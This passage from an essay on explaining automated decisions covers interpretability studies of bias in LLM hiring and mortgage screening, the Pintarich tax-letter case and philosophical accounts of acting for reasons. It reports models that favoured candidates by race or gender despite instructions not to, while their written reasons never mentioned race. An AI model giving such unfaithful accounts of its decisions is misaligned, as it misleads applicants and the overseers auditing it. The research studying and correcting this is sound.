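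Their approach is harder to apply to Ben, who was third in Megan's class and dropped from an A to a B. The prediction allowed two As, so if Ben argues that he should have been second, he is asking for another student's A, and a fair review would have to hear from that student too. Raising Megan's grade would not displace anyone in her class, but if many students won similar reviews, the share of A*s would rise, and students from other years who competed with them for places could fairly complain.

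These drawbacks are a reason to limit reviews to students with good evidence, not to refuse all reviews. On Huang and Grote's view, Ofqual might have been right to use the model and Megan's grade might still have been wrong, so she should have had a way to make her case. The reversal on 17 August didn't give her one. She got her A* because the rule changed, without anyone looking at her physics work. A review might have led to the same grade, or to an A with a reason based on her own work.

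## What the internal features of a hiring model can explain to an applicant

Megan could have worked out her grade on paper if her college had given her the figures, but an applicant can't do the same when a large language model reads their résumé. The model performs billions of calculations for every few words it reads, and none of the numbers has a label like "GCSE band". Researchers can still find some patterns inside these models that they can name and change, and they have tried this on models that screen job applicants.

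In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 real résumés from IT workers and asked whether each candidate should get an interview. (Marks works at Anthropic, which makes some of the models they tested.) They ran each résumé several times, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, the shortest of which was little more than a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

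In one pair, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended an interview for Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, although they had the same engineering degree, the same IT career and the same military background. (The reasons it wrote for such decisions never mentioned race or gender.)

The instructions worked when the prompts were short. The racial gap in interview recommendations was about two percentage points or less in the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in one open-weight model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking commercial models to reason in writing before answering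 removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gap stayed about the same when they deleted it. Later work suggests that the wording of a job advertisement can matter a lot. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language favoured non-white candidates and that coded language about cultural fit disadvantaged them. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, describes higher scores for women as widespread but suggests that which gender scores higher may depend on how the prompt frames the task. An applicant who knows only which model an employer uses therefore can't tell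 whom it is likely to favour.

### Finding race inside a model

A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer of the network. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behaviour by what happens in these layers. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes its two main objects of study, internal features and circuits. An internal feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a concept. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a recognisable procedure, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

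A direction is a set of fixed weights, one for each number in the list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a single score that is high for some texts and low for others. To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations separately for short invented scenarios about white people and about Black people, then subtracted one average from the other. They also scaled the result so that numbers that vary a lot anyway would not dominate it. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

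They then edited the activations at every layer while the model read a résumé, moving the reading for race to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (⟨v,u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction for race (with length 1), ⟨v,u⟩ is the reading along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings. Suppose there are only two activations and the first represents race, with an average of 3 for white people and −1 for Black people. The midpoint is then 1. If the résumé produces (2.6, 5) under Todd's name and (−0.8, 5) under Tamika's, the edit changes both to (1, 5), so the later layers receive the same activations for both names.

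Real models have thousands of activations in each list. The edit was not perfect, but it reduced the gaps in the four open-weight models to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all cases. The models kept most of their general abilities, and their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a model might carry information about race without using it. If the model had not been using this direction, changing it would have left the gap the same, so the edit could have disproved the explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes falsifiability part of its definition of the field, along with the requirements that explanations be causal and describe what is really in the network.

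Babic and colleagues dismissed SHAP and LIME as rationalisations because they only approximate a model's outputs. Karvonen and Marks also worked after the fact, but they intervened in the model itself and measured the effect. This difference weakens one of the arguments against giving Tom an explanation of his place in the kidney queue.

### Levels of explanation

When Todd asks "why me?", he may want to know what about his case made the difference, why that should count, why the employer uses this rule at all, or why it refused him and not someone like him. Suppose the employer had used Mistral's model, whose internals researchers can examine, and had refused him in the same way. Someone could then explain the refusal at six levels.

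| Level | What an explanation would cite | What it could help Todd understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 24 billion numbers and the arithmetic done with them | Almost nothing by themselves |
| Internal features and circuits | Directions for race, gender or expertise | What made the difference, and by what route |
| Input variables | His name, his résumé, the text about the company | What made the difference, and what set him apart from Tamika |
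| Training task | Predicting text and following instructions | Why the model responds to such things at all |
| Deployer's purpose | Cutting 200 applications down to 20 interviews | Why the employer uses this rule |
| Social setting | Why a name suggests a race, or who can have an unbroken career | Why people like him do better or worse |

The idea that one system allows several explanations owes much to the vision researcher David Marr, who described three levels of analysis in 1982. One of his examples was a supermarket till. At the computational level, the till adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the bill should not depend on the order in which the cashier scans the goods. At the algorithmic level, it adds digit by digit and carries. At the implementational level, gears or chips carry out these steps.

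In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) applies this scheme to machine learning by attaching questions to each level. The computational level concerns *what* a system does, meaning how its outputs depend on its inputs, and *why* it does that, meaning what regularity in the world its behaviour tracks. The algorithmic level concerns *how* it gets from input to output, and the implementational level concerns *where* in the hardware this happens. The people who build a system need answers about how and where to repair it. Zednik thinks that applicants mostly need answers about why, and that these come from "looking out" at the world rather than "looking inside" the system. For instance, a refused borrower should learn that low incomes are associated with unpaid loans, but she doesn't need to learn how the software represents her income.

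His "why" comes closer to justification than the others, because it can reveal that a system tracks the wrong thing. He retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy ones under cloud, so the network was actually classifying the photographs by weather. But a system can also track a real regularity that nobody should act on. When Marr asks whether a computation is appropriate, he means how well it suits its environment, and a hiring model could suit an unfair labour market very well.

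If Zednik is right about applicants, Todd has no use for a direction in Mistral's activations. Other writers on Marr are less willing to assign different levels to different audiences. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) holds that understanding a neural system ultimately requires all three levels, even if a single study can't cover them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that, until someone interprets a trained network's internals, we can say nothing interesting about its algorithmic level, only that the lists of numbers are its representations and that running it is its algorithm.

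### What made the difference to Todd

A gap of 11 points describes many decisions, but Todd wants to know about his own. Suppose a model recommends 45 of 100 candidates when they have Black-associated names and 34 of the same 100 when they have white-associated ones, and no candidate is recommended only under the white name. Of the 66 candidates it refuses under white names, it would have recommended 11, or one in six, under Black names, and refused the other 55 under either. If Todd is among the 55, race does not explain why he missed the interview, although it may have counted against him. He might still have grounds to complain about the basis of the decision, as did the woman who lacked a certificate the employer had not thought about.

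Finding out which group Todd is in requires only a second prompt with a different name. The second prompt should change only one thing. Tamika and Todd differ in both race and gender, so comparing only those two names can't show which mattered. Zednik seems to be right that nobody has to look inside the model at this point.

Examining a model's internal features is more useful when the applicant's file doesn't state race. Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés that had no names but listed membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. But the colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, so this result alone can't show that race was responsible. Karvonen and Marks then applied the race edit, which they had derived from the invented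 scenarios, and it removed most of the gap. They accept that this does not isolate race completely, but call it their strongest evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

An applicant has good reason to care why their college counted. If they are told only that it counted, they can argue about which colleges are good. Telling them that it counted because the model used it as a proxy for their race is an accusation of discrimination. An audit of the inputs would support only the claim that the college counted.

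One of Zednik's own examples raises the same problem. He imagines a loan model that combines many facts about an applicant into something like a character trait and classifies a man who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy. Zednik presents this as something the engineers would want to know, since they might want to change the category. But the applicant would surely want to know it too. If he knew, he could reply that he was young at the time, or that the fraud also fooled professional investors. He would not think to say so if the bank told him only that his financial history had counted against him.

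Editing the model to test one person's case can mislead, because the edit may also change decisions for reasons other than bias, and averages can hide this. In realistic prompts, the edit raised the share of candidates whom Gemma-3 12B recommended from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But closing a racial gap of 12 points, the largest they report in their main results, entirely by accepting more white candidates would raise the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add another 6. The rise of 13.5 points suggests that the edit also raised this model's acceptance rate for some other reason. If Todd's refusal became an acceptance under the edit, the researchers could not yet conclude that he was refused because of his race. They would have to check whether the same résumé under a Black-associated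 name also did better.

### Features that could have mattered

Some internal differences can change decisions without showing up in ordinary results. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft, studies mortgage decisions by language models. It uses 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. Gemma-3 12B approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names, a difference of two applications.

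Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two sets of applications grew from layer to layer before almost disappearing at the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations for 32 approved applications with white names, moving them towards the Black average. At the strongest setting, doing this in some of the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Such changes to the activations hardly ever turned a refusal into an approval. In Qwen2.5, another open-weight model, the method mainly changed decisions on Black-associated names, and in Llama-3.1 it did not reliably change decisions at all.

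Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors should test a model's internals as well as its outputs, since fair results can hide a bias that might emerge later. Karvonen and Marks give regulators a reason to take this seriously, because their models looked fair until the prompts became realistic. But the finding explains much less to an applicant who has already been turned down. Tripathy and Buckmann estimate the average difference at about 1 per cent of the size of a typical activation, and their strongest push was 40 times that difference, or about 40 per cent of the activation's size. Control pushes based on pairs of names from the same racial group did far less, but they were also smaller. The effect of the strongest push does not show that the much smaller average difference changed the applicant's result.

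The ordinary results are more relevant to an individual applicant. In 22 of the 1,500 pairs, the model approved only one of the two applications: the one with the white name in 12 pairs and the one with the Black name in 10. These nearly cancel out, so an auditor who compares approval rates finds nothing wrong. But the name still changed the outcome for 22 fictional applicants, and a real applicant in that position could fairly complain that the decision was arbitrary, whether or not the model was biased against a group.

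### Checking the criterion an employer gives

If the employer tells Todd that it selects people for their expertise, internal features can help check whether the model did this. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction that represents expertise in models' activations. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences by self-described beginners. They then shifted the models' activations along this direction while the models made hiring decisions on Karvonen and Marks's résumés.

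| Model | Hired with expertise turned down | Hired with no change | Hired with expertise turned up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction clearly can affect all three models. To find out whether it did so in ordinary decisions, Fuentes and Mueller compared the readings for accepted and rejected candidates. In the Gemma models, accepted candidates had higher readings for expertise, as the employer would hope. In Llama, rejected candidates often had the higher readings, and the model relied more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork. An employer using Llama might therefore be wrong to tell Todd that expertise decided the outcome, even if the employer believed it.

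The result depends on what counts as expertise. Fuentes and Mueller built a second direction by comparing résumés that suited a job with résumés from unrelated professions. Accepted candidates had much higher readings on it in both Gemma and Llama. So Llama did favour people whose background fitted the job, though it did not consistently favour people who resembled self-described experts. Some connection with hiring was to be expected, because Fuentes and Mueller chose where to measure the second direction partly by how strongly it pushed a model towards "yes". Which of the two directions represents the employer's criterion depends on what the employer meant, and no measurement of the model can settle that. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field needs philosophers to help clarify its concepts. "Expertise" needs such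 work before anyone relies on it in a letter to an applicant.

Even if the feature matched the criterion perfectly, Todd could still object to the criterion. He might doubt, for instance, that a network administrator needs much adaptability. He could make this objection without deciding whether internal features amount to the model's own *reasons*.

The racial gap illustrates the same limit. People who agree on every fact about the race direction could still disagree about a gap that helps Black candidates. Someone who thinks employers should favour historically excluded groups might defend it, while someone who thinks race should never count would condemn it. But this employer is not free to defend the gap that way afterwards, because it told the model to ignore race, and one of the four instructions explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups. If it assures Todd that it judged everyone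 on their qualifications alone, the race edit is evidence that this is false. A causal finding can therefore defeat a justification by refuting one of its factual claims, even if people disagree about whether the gap is unjust.

### The rule and the people it favours

In the hospital case, the most revealing fact about the algorithm was its training target, medical costs. A general language model's training target is much less revealing, because its developers trained it to predict text and follow instructions, and nobody chose a target for hiring. The closest thing to a hiring rule is the prompt, which the employer wrote. To learn why the employer uses this rule, Todd would have to ask why the employer selects for fit with the company's culture, or why it lets a language model do the first round of screening.

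Correcting a model's internals would not fix a bad answer to those questions. Kasirzadeh and Klein's *The Ethical Gravity Thesis* argues that ethical problems at a higher level of analysis pass down to the levels below it. How a system is built can add new problems but can't remove the general ones. The problem in Karvonen and Marks's experiment was an added one, since the instruction to ignore race was reasonable and the model failed to follow it. If the employer's criterion were itself unfair, neutralising the race direction would only make the model apply that criterion more faithfully.

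Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that some outputs need a socio-structural explanation, one that cites the institutions, norms and divisions of labour around the model. In their invented example, a hiring model recommends men for senior posts at a technology company. A SHAP analysis attributes one man's advantage to his ten years of leadership experience, which add 0.4 to his score, while a woman's seven years add 0.2. This is accurate but incomplete. The model also deducts 0.1 for each year of a career gap longer than six months. Forty per cent of the women have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, while 10 per cent of the men have gaps, averaging one year. If all these gaps are long enough to count, the rule lowers the average woman's score by 0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 points and the average man's by 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The rule treats equal gaps equally, but women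 still lose ten times as many points on average because society expects them to do most of the childcare.

Researchers would not find this expectation in any direction inside the model, however well they understood the network. Once people know about it, they can also consider remedies other than editing the model. Smart and Kasirzadeh propose, among other things, limiting how much continuous experience can add to a score, and having a person review any candidate who ranks lower mainly because a career gap lowered their score by more than 0.2. A woman with a gap of 2.5 years would lose 0.25 and qualify for the review.

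Their explanation is still causal, though, and it is primarily about a group. It explains why women do worse under the rule, but a particular woman may have taken two years off because she was ill, and then norms about childcare have nothing to do with her low score. The explanation also doesn't show by itself that the penalty is wrong. It does weaken one justification the company might give, that people with unbroken careers are more committed to their work, because it gives another reason why some careers have breaks.

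Smart and Kasirzadeh borrow a simpler case from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel about why one person succeeds and a similar person doesn't. A teacher decides in advance to give a class of 50 one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. The originality and thoughtfulness of her exam do not explain her grade, since several other students may have written exams with the same qualities. She got the A because her exam was the best and the teacher allowed only one A.

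Employers with few interviews to offer are in the teacher's position, but the models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment were not, because they assessed one résumé at a time without comparing candidates. In one version of the prompt, Karvonen and Marks told Claude 4 Sonnet that the company had over 200 applications and could interview 20 people. It recommended 39 per cent of the candidates. In a pool of exactly 200 similar candidates, that would be 78 people, from whom somebody would have to choose 20. The model's decisions would account for 122 of the 180 rejections. The other 58 people would have been rejected when the company chose among those the model had recommended, and research on the network could not explain that choice.

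### What the tools can rule out

A mechanistic explanation can therefore sometimes answer an applicant who asks "why did this happen to me?" It can identify what made the difference and show that an account of the employer's criterion is false. It is much less able to prove an employer innocent. Finding one route by which race affected Todd's result refutes the claim that race played no part, but confirming that claim would require checking every route. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, because researchers can identify one computation that contributes to a behaviour and miss others.

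A search of a model's features can also miss information that affects its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann examined Gemma with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks activations into thousands of separate features, and found none that represented race. Yet they had already changed the model's decisions by using the average difference between Black and white names. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that their autoencoders were too small to isolate it. An expert who used only this tool might have told an applicant, in good faith, that the model contained nothing about race.

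Hiring decisions of this kind are relatively easy to study because the model answers with a single word. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific piece of text, and behaviour over a long answer is much harder to trace. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* adds that most of the field's successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. These methods explain a model far less well when an employer lets it search the web for a candidate, exchange messages with him and write an assessment.

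Even in the easier case, an employer that neutralises the race direction can't promise Todd that his name made no difference. The largest gap Karvonen and Marks found after the edit was a little under 2.5 points. Among 200 résumés, a gap that size means at least about five people would get a different answer under a different name.

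## Whether a prediction model can have reasons, and the Australian tax letter case

Tests could prove that Todd's race caused a hiring model to refuse him without showing that race was the model's *reason* for refusing him. Everyday English uses "reason" for both. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, accept that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason why a bank refused a loan, though they doubt that it explains the refusal. Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, separates the reasons why something happened from the reasons *for which* someone acted. If he oversleeps and misses a lecture, oversleeping is a reason why he missed it, but he did not miss it for that reason. If he went to his doctor because he kept oversleeping, oversleeping would be a reason for which he acted.

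Nobody can disclose a motivating reason unless someone or something acted on it. In an Australian tax dispute, a court found that the most important sentence in an official letter had no such reason behind it.

### A letter that its sender had not read

The facts come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. According to Celantano's notes, Pintarich was to pay the tax, A$821,762.75, while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing to take to his bank.

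Celantano typed some details into one of the office's hundreds of letter templates, and the system produced and sent a letter in the name of a deputy commissioner. The office agreed in the letter to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including estimated interest, by 30 January. This was only about $17,000 more than the tax. Celantano had not read the letter and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got there. The bank relied on the letter when it lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. The office then kept considering his request, and in May 2015 it demanded another $344,604.90 in interest.

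Pintarich argued that the office had waived the rest of the interest in December and could not decide the matter again. All three judges agreed that his was the natural reading of the letter, but two, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich could pay, but not about the interest. He even believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to waive more than $75,000. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare.

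Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a decision had been made because an officer with the authority to decide had, in the course of his ordinary work, sent a letter that anyone would have taken for one. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter and then signs the typist's mistaken version without checking it. If officials could disown a letter by testifying that they had meant something else, nobody could rely on what the government wrote to them. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare. Departments already used software to make decisions in bulk, with people involved only on review, and he wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

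AUSPUBLAW's commentary on the case, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), describes the majority's two elements as requirements for a *valid* decision. Kerr largely accepted them as such, but he objected that the majority used them to find that there had been no decision at all, which left Pintarich with nothing to enforce.

The majority recognised that its test might not suit every issue. A shire in Western Australia once received two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. A court held that by granting one application, the shire had also decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had considered the refusal separately.

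The software in Pintarich's case only filled in a template. The majority's test would matter much more for a model whose scores trigger refusals automatically. If nobody considers an application, it is doubtful that anyone has reached a conclusion about it. The statute Pintarich sued under gives people a right to written reasons for many decisions, but the case does not settle whether automatic refusals count as decisions. Parliament can pass a law that makes them count, as it did in the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which lets a computer program make decisions that stand as the agency's own. Such a law still cannot supply a reason for which anyone made the decision.

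### What acting for a reason requires

Suppose a very simple scoring model starts every applicant at 0.3 and adds 0.2 for each past default, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.6. An applicant with two defaults scores 0.7 and is refused. With one default she would have scored 0.5 and got the loan, so her second default helped cause the refusal. Philosophers disagree about what else would have to be true for that default to be the model's reason for scoring her higher.

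Donald Davidson gave the classic causal answer in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A man flips a switch because he wants light and believes that the switch will turn it on. Davidson argued that this desire and belief explain the act only if they cause it, since people often have one reason for doing something and do it for another. By his standard, the scoring model has no reasons because it has no desires. We might treat the entry "two defaults" as a sort of belief. But although the engineers and the bank wanted borrowers to repay, nothing in the formula 0.3 + 0.2 × defaults corresponds to that desire.

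Davidson later added that a desire and a belief must cause an act in the right way to be the reason for it, and he despaired of saying exactly what way that is. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused this, but he did not let go for that reason. So even if researchers found something like a belief and a desire inside a larger model, and showed that these caused an output, they would still have to show that these caused it in the right way.

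In Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), by contrast, an act is intentional if we can ask the agent "why?" in a sense that calls for a reason. The question does not apply if the agent can truthfully reply, "I wasn't aware I was doing that," which is close to what Celantano said about the sentence on interest. Anscombe also held that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. This fits Celantano's case, since he meant to send a letter about payment but did not mean to waive anything.

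The scoring model can't answer questions, but that alone doesn't settle the matter, because Anscombe thought that a cat stalking a bird has an intention although it can't state one. The cat creeps forward in order to catch the bird, however, whereas adding 0.2 is not a step the model takes towards anything. On her account too, the defaults are only a cause. (A language model could write an answer to "why?", though whether the answer reports what produced its output is another matter.)

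T. M. Scanlon and Jonathan Dancy both connect acting for a reason with taking something to count in favour of the act. For Dancy, the reason is what the agent believes, for instance that the applicant defaulted twice, rather than the state of believing it. Her defaults are therefore the right sort of thing to be a reason, but the scoring model has no view about whether they count. Scanlon stresses in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that attitudes based on reasons change with a person's judgement of those reasons. A loan officer who learns that both defaults came from a short illness may conclude that they reveal little about the future and worry less, while the model's weight stays at 0.2.

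Daniel Dennett's standard is much less demanding. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he argues that we can attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by doing so. People playing chess against a computer do this when they expect it to protect its queen. We could likewise say that the scoring model believes defaulters are risky and wants to warn the bank, which would make her defaults its reason. But the formula already predicts every score exactly, so these attributions don't improve our predictions.

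Dennett's stance is more useful when a model is too complicated to follow. Oddly, this seems to mean that a bank could strengthen the case that its model has reasons by making the model harder to understand. But the predictions made by taking the stance would still have to succeed. Someone who treated Mistral's hiring model as wanting to obey its instructions, for example, would not have expected its racial gap to widen once the prompt described the company.

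In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book about moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process behind an act responds to reasons. The process should register a range of reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern we can understand, and those reasons should at least sometimes lead to a different act. Taking away one default lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.5, so the model does respond to one fact that is a reason. But telling the bank about the illness changes nothing, because the application form has no box for it. A larger model with more boxes would come closer to the pattern, though more boxes would not meet Fischer and Ravizza's further requirement that the process be the agent's own, which for them involves the agent having taken responsibility for it.

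### Autonomous weapons and the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that something would be wrong with using weapons that select and kill people without a human choosing each target, even if the weapons made moral decisions as well as soldiers do. Anyone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons, they argue, and a machine can't. They consider Scanlon's account, on which taking something as a reason means having belief-like attitudes about what counts, and a rival account on which the consideration must seem salient to the agent. They think artificial systems are incapable of either.

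To show why this matters, they imagine a racist who joins a just war to kill people of an ethnic group he hates, but who follows the rules and kills only legitimate targets. Most of us would object to sending him, even though he does only what a better soldier would do. They also imagine a sociopath who is indifferent to moral considerations. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it has no bad motives either.

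This objection concerns how life-and-death decisions are made, so it bears more on Tom's place in the kidney queue than on a loan. Purves and his co-authors accept that a large enough improvement in performance could outweigh it. They also concede the awkward result that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to the objection, while an ordinary landmine would not, because only the first selects whom to kill. Likewise, a model that sorted kidney patients by need would be open to the objection, but drawing lots would not. A patient in urgent need would probably still prefer the model, so the objection, even if sound, seems a fairly weak guide to what Tom can demand.

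The scoring model is also easier to dismiss than some other machines would be. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a robot useful in war would have to make the distinctions soldiers make, such as friend from foe, and that because it would sometimes err, it should be able to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. A machine that changed its conduct when people showed it that it had done wrong would satisfy much more of Fischer and Ravizza's test than a lender's model does. When a refused applicant complains, the model's weight on defaults stays the same unless a person hears her and changes it.

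### Reasons in a functional sense

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set a lower standard, which lets them speak of a system's motivating reasons without assuming it is aware. On their "functional" picture, a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining the output. The two defaults raise the applicant's score, so they can be the model's reason for the higher score.

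Baum and colleagues imagine Herbert, a personnel manager who makes hiring decisions with advice from an opaque system. He places April, a Black applicant, among the best three, but the system does not. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may have found a pattern he missed, for example that people with her excellent qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell, so whichever way he decides, his choice is arbitrary. If he follows the system, he knows that he is rejecting April but not whether he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for the decision in a case like this unless he can learn why the system made its recommendation.

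He also needs to know what role each piece of information played. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. A system might treat the bribe as cancelling the credit for a Yale degree, as a separate mark against April, or as both. Say every applicant starts with 5 points, a Yale degree adds 2, and the system recommends anyone with at least 6. If the bribe only cancels the credit, April has 5 points. If she keeps the credit but the bribe subtracts 3 points, she has 4. She would have had 7 without the bribe under either rule, so the counterfactual explanation "you would have been recommended but for the bribe" is true of both. Herbert could distinguish the rules by entering a bribe for someone who did not go to Yale. That person would keep 5 points under the first rule and drop to 2 under the second.

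The difference matters to him because he might accept one rule and reject the other. It also shows that causal facts about a model can closely mirror the structure of an argument. But information can affect an output without functioning as a reason. Suppose a language model tends to pick whichever of two résumés comes first. The order is part of its input and helps determine the result, yet nobody would call it a reason to choose that candidate. The functional picture needs to exclude such cases, and "plays a certain role" is too vague to do so.

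Another difficulty is that large networks may contain no process that resembles reasoning. Baum and colleagues suggest that people can then construct reason explanations that are good enough by interpreting the system's behaviour from outside. A developer might build a simpler system that makes much the same recommendations in similar cases and take the reasons from that, as LIME takes weights from a simple formula. But Baum and colleagues also want explanations to avoid confabulation and to cite the information that actually contributed to the output, and a reason that exists only in the simpler system did not contribute to April's rejection.

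They reply that our accounts of human action also simplify far more complicated processes. This is true, but with people we can sometimes discover that there was nothing to simplify. Anyone interpreting the tax office by its behaviour would have concluded that it had a reason to settle the debt for $839,115.43. The judges looked at Celantano's notes and testimony, and found that he had none. (We could also ask what reasons a sensible manager would have had for rejecting April. The answer might help to justify the rejection, but nobody acted on those reasons.)

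Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects Baum and colleagues' proposal and a similar one by Zerilli. Some theories of motivating reasons, including Davidson's, appeal to an agent's causal states or dispositions. Graff argues it is unclear how the states of an opaque model could ground the normative attitudes that such reasons involve. On other, interpretative theories, an explanation by reasons shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Anyone who offers such an explanation must be able to answer further questions, such as why the decision-maker thinks defaults matter, and these questions make sense only if the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. For the scoring model, the only answer is that the weight of 0.2 fitted the old loans. Graff recommends treating the output of tools like LIME as causal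 explanation, and warns that talk of reasons may lead people to rely on these systems too much.

Schmidt, Baum and colleagues still defend the opposing view. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, they argue that it can be right to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons, starting from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. The 2022 paper suggests how such an argument might go. A system that works well responds, across many situations, to facts that really are reasons, so its success is not luck. But a system could do this without having any attitude to those facts, just as a good lock responds reliably to the right key because a locksmith made it that way.

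### The bank's own reasons

On another view, the reasons for an automated refusal belong to the people who run the bank, who can act for reasons even if a model cannot. The manager who adopts the simple scoring model knows that it counts defaults and believes that past defaults predict future ones. She may never hear of the applicant, but by adopting the rule she decides what will happen to anyone with two defaults, much as the shire refused one polo tournament by granting the other. On this view, the defaults are the bank's reason for refusing the applicant, and the bank uses the model to act on that reason.

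*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers a military version of this view, in which a weapon's behaviour might directly express its commanders' reasons for deploying it. The paper denies that this possibility gives us grounds to prefer human troops.

The view also fits Kerr's dissent. He would not let the tax office disown a letter on the ground that its software had produced words no officer intended, and a bank should not be able to disown a refusal on that ground either. But an institution can be responsible for a decision without having had a reason for it. Kerr could hold the office to the letter without claiming that Celantano had weighed the case for waiving the interest.

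Difficulties arise when the people who adopt a model misunderstand it. Suppose Todd's employer wants experts and believes that a certain model selects them, so adopts it. The model then screens Todd out because of his name. The employer's desire and belief helped cause the refusal, just as the climber's helped cause the fall. But although expertise was the employer's reason for using the model, nobody refused Todd for that reason.

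### What a right to reasons could demand

If models have no reasons, a law entitling people to "the system's reasons" would entitle them to nothing. The applicant could still ask what produced her score and whether it warranted a refusal. If a loan officer had refused her, she could also have asked how he interpreted her defaults. After an automatic refusal, that question has no answer because nobody considered her defaults. Anyone who thinks decision-makers owe people proper consideration, as Grant, Behrends and Basl do, would have to object to the automatic refusal itself.

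If the functional sense of "reason" is enough, the bank can satisfy the right by telling her which facts raised her score, by how much, and whether any of them changed the effect of others. She would find this useful, but it is still a causal explanation. Calling it "our system's reasons" in a letter might even do harm, because the phrase suggests that something weighed her circumstances and could have reached a different view. She may write back about her illness, when she needed to know that the form had no box for it and that only a member of staff could take it into account.

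The deployer's view gives her somebody to question, and it works well for the simple model. With an opaque model, the manager can explain why she trusts it and why she chose the threshold, but not what the model relied on in this case. Critics can object that the bank has a reason for its policy but none specific to this person.

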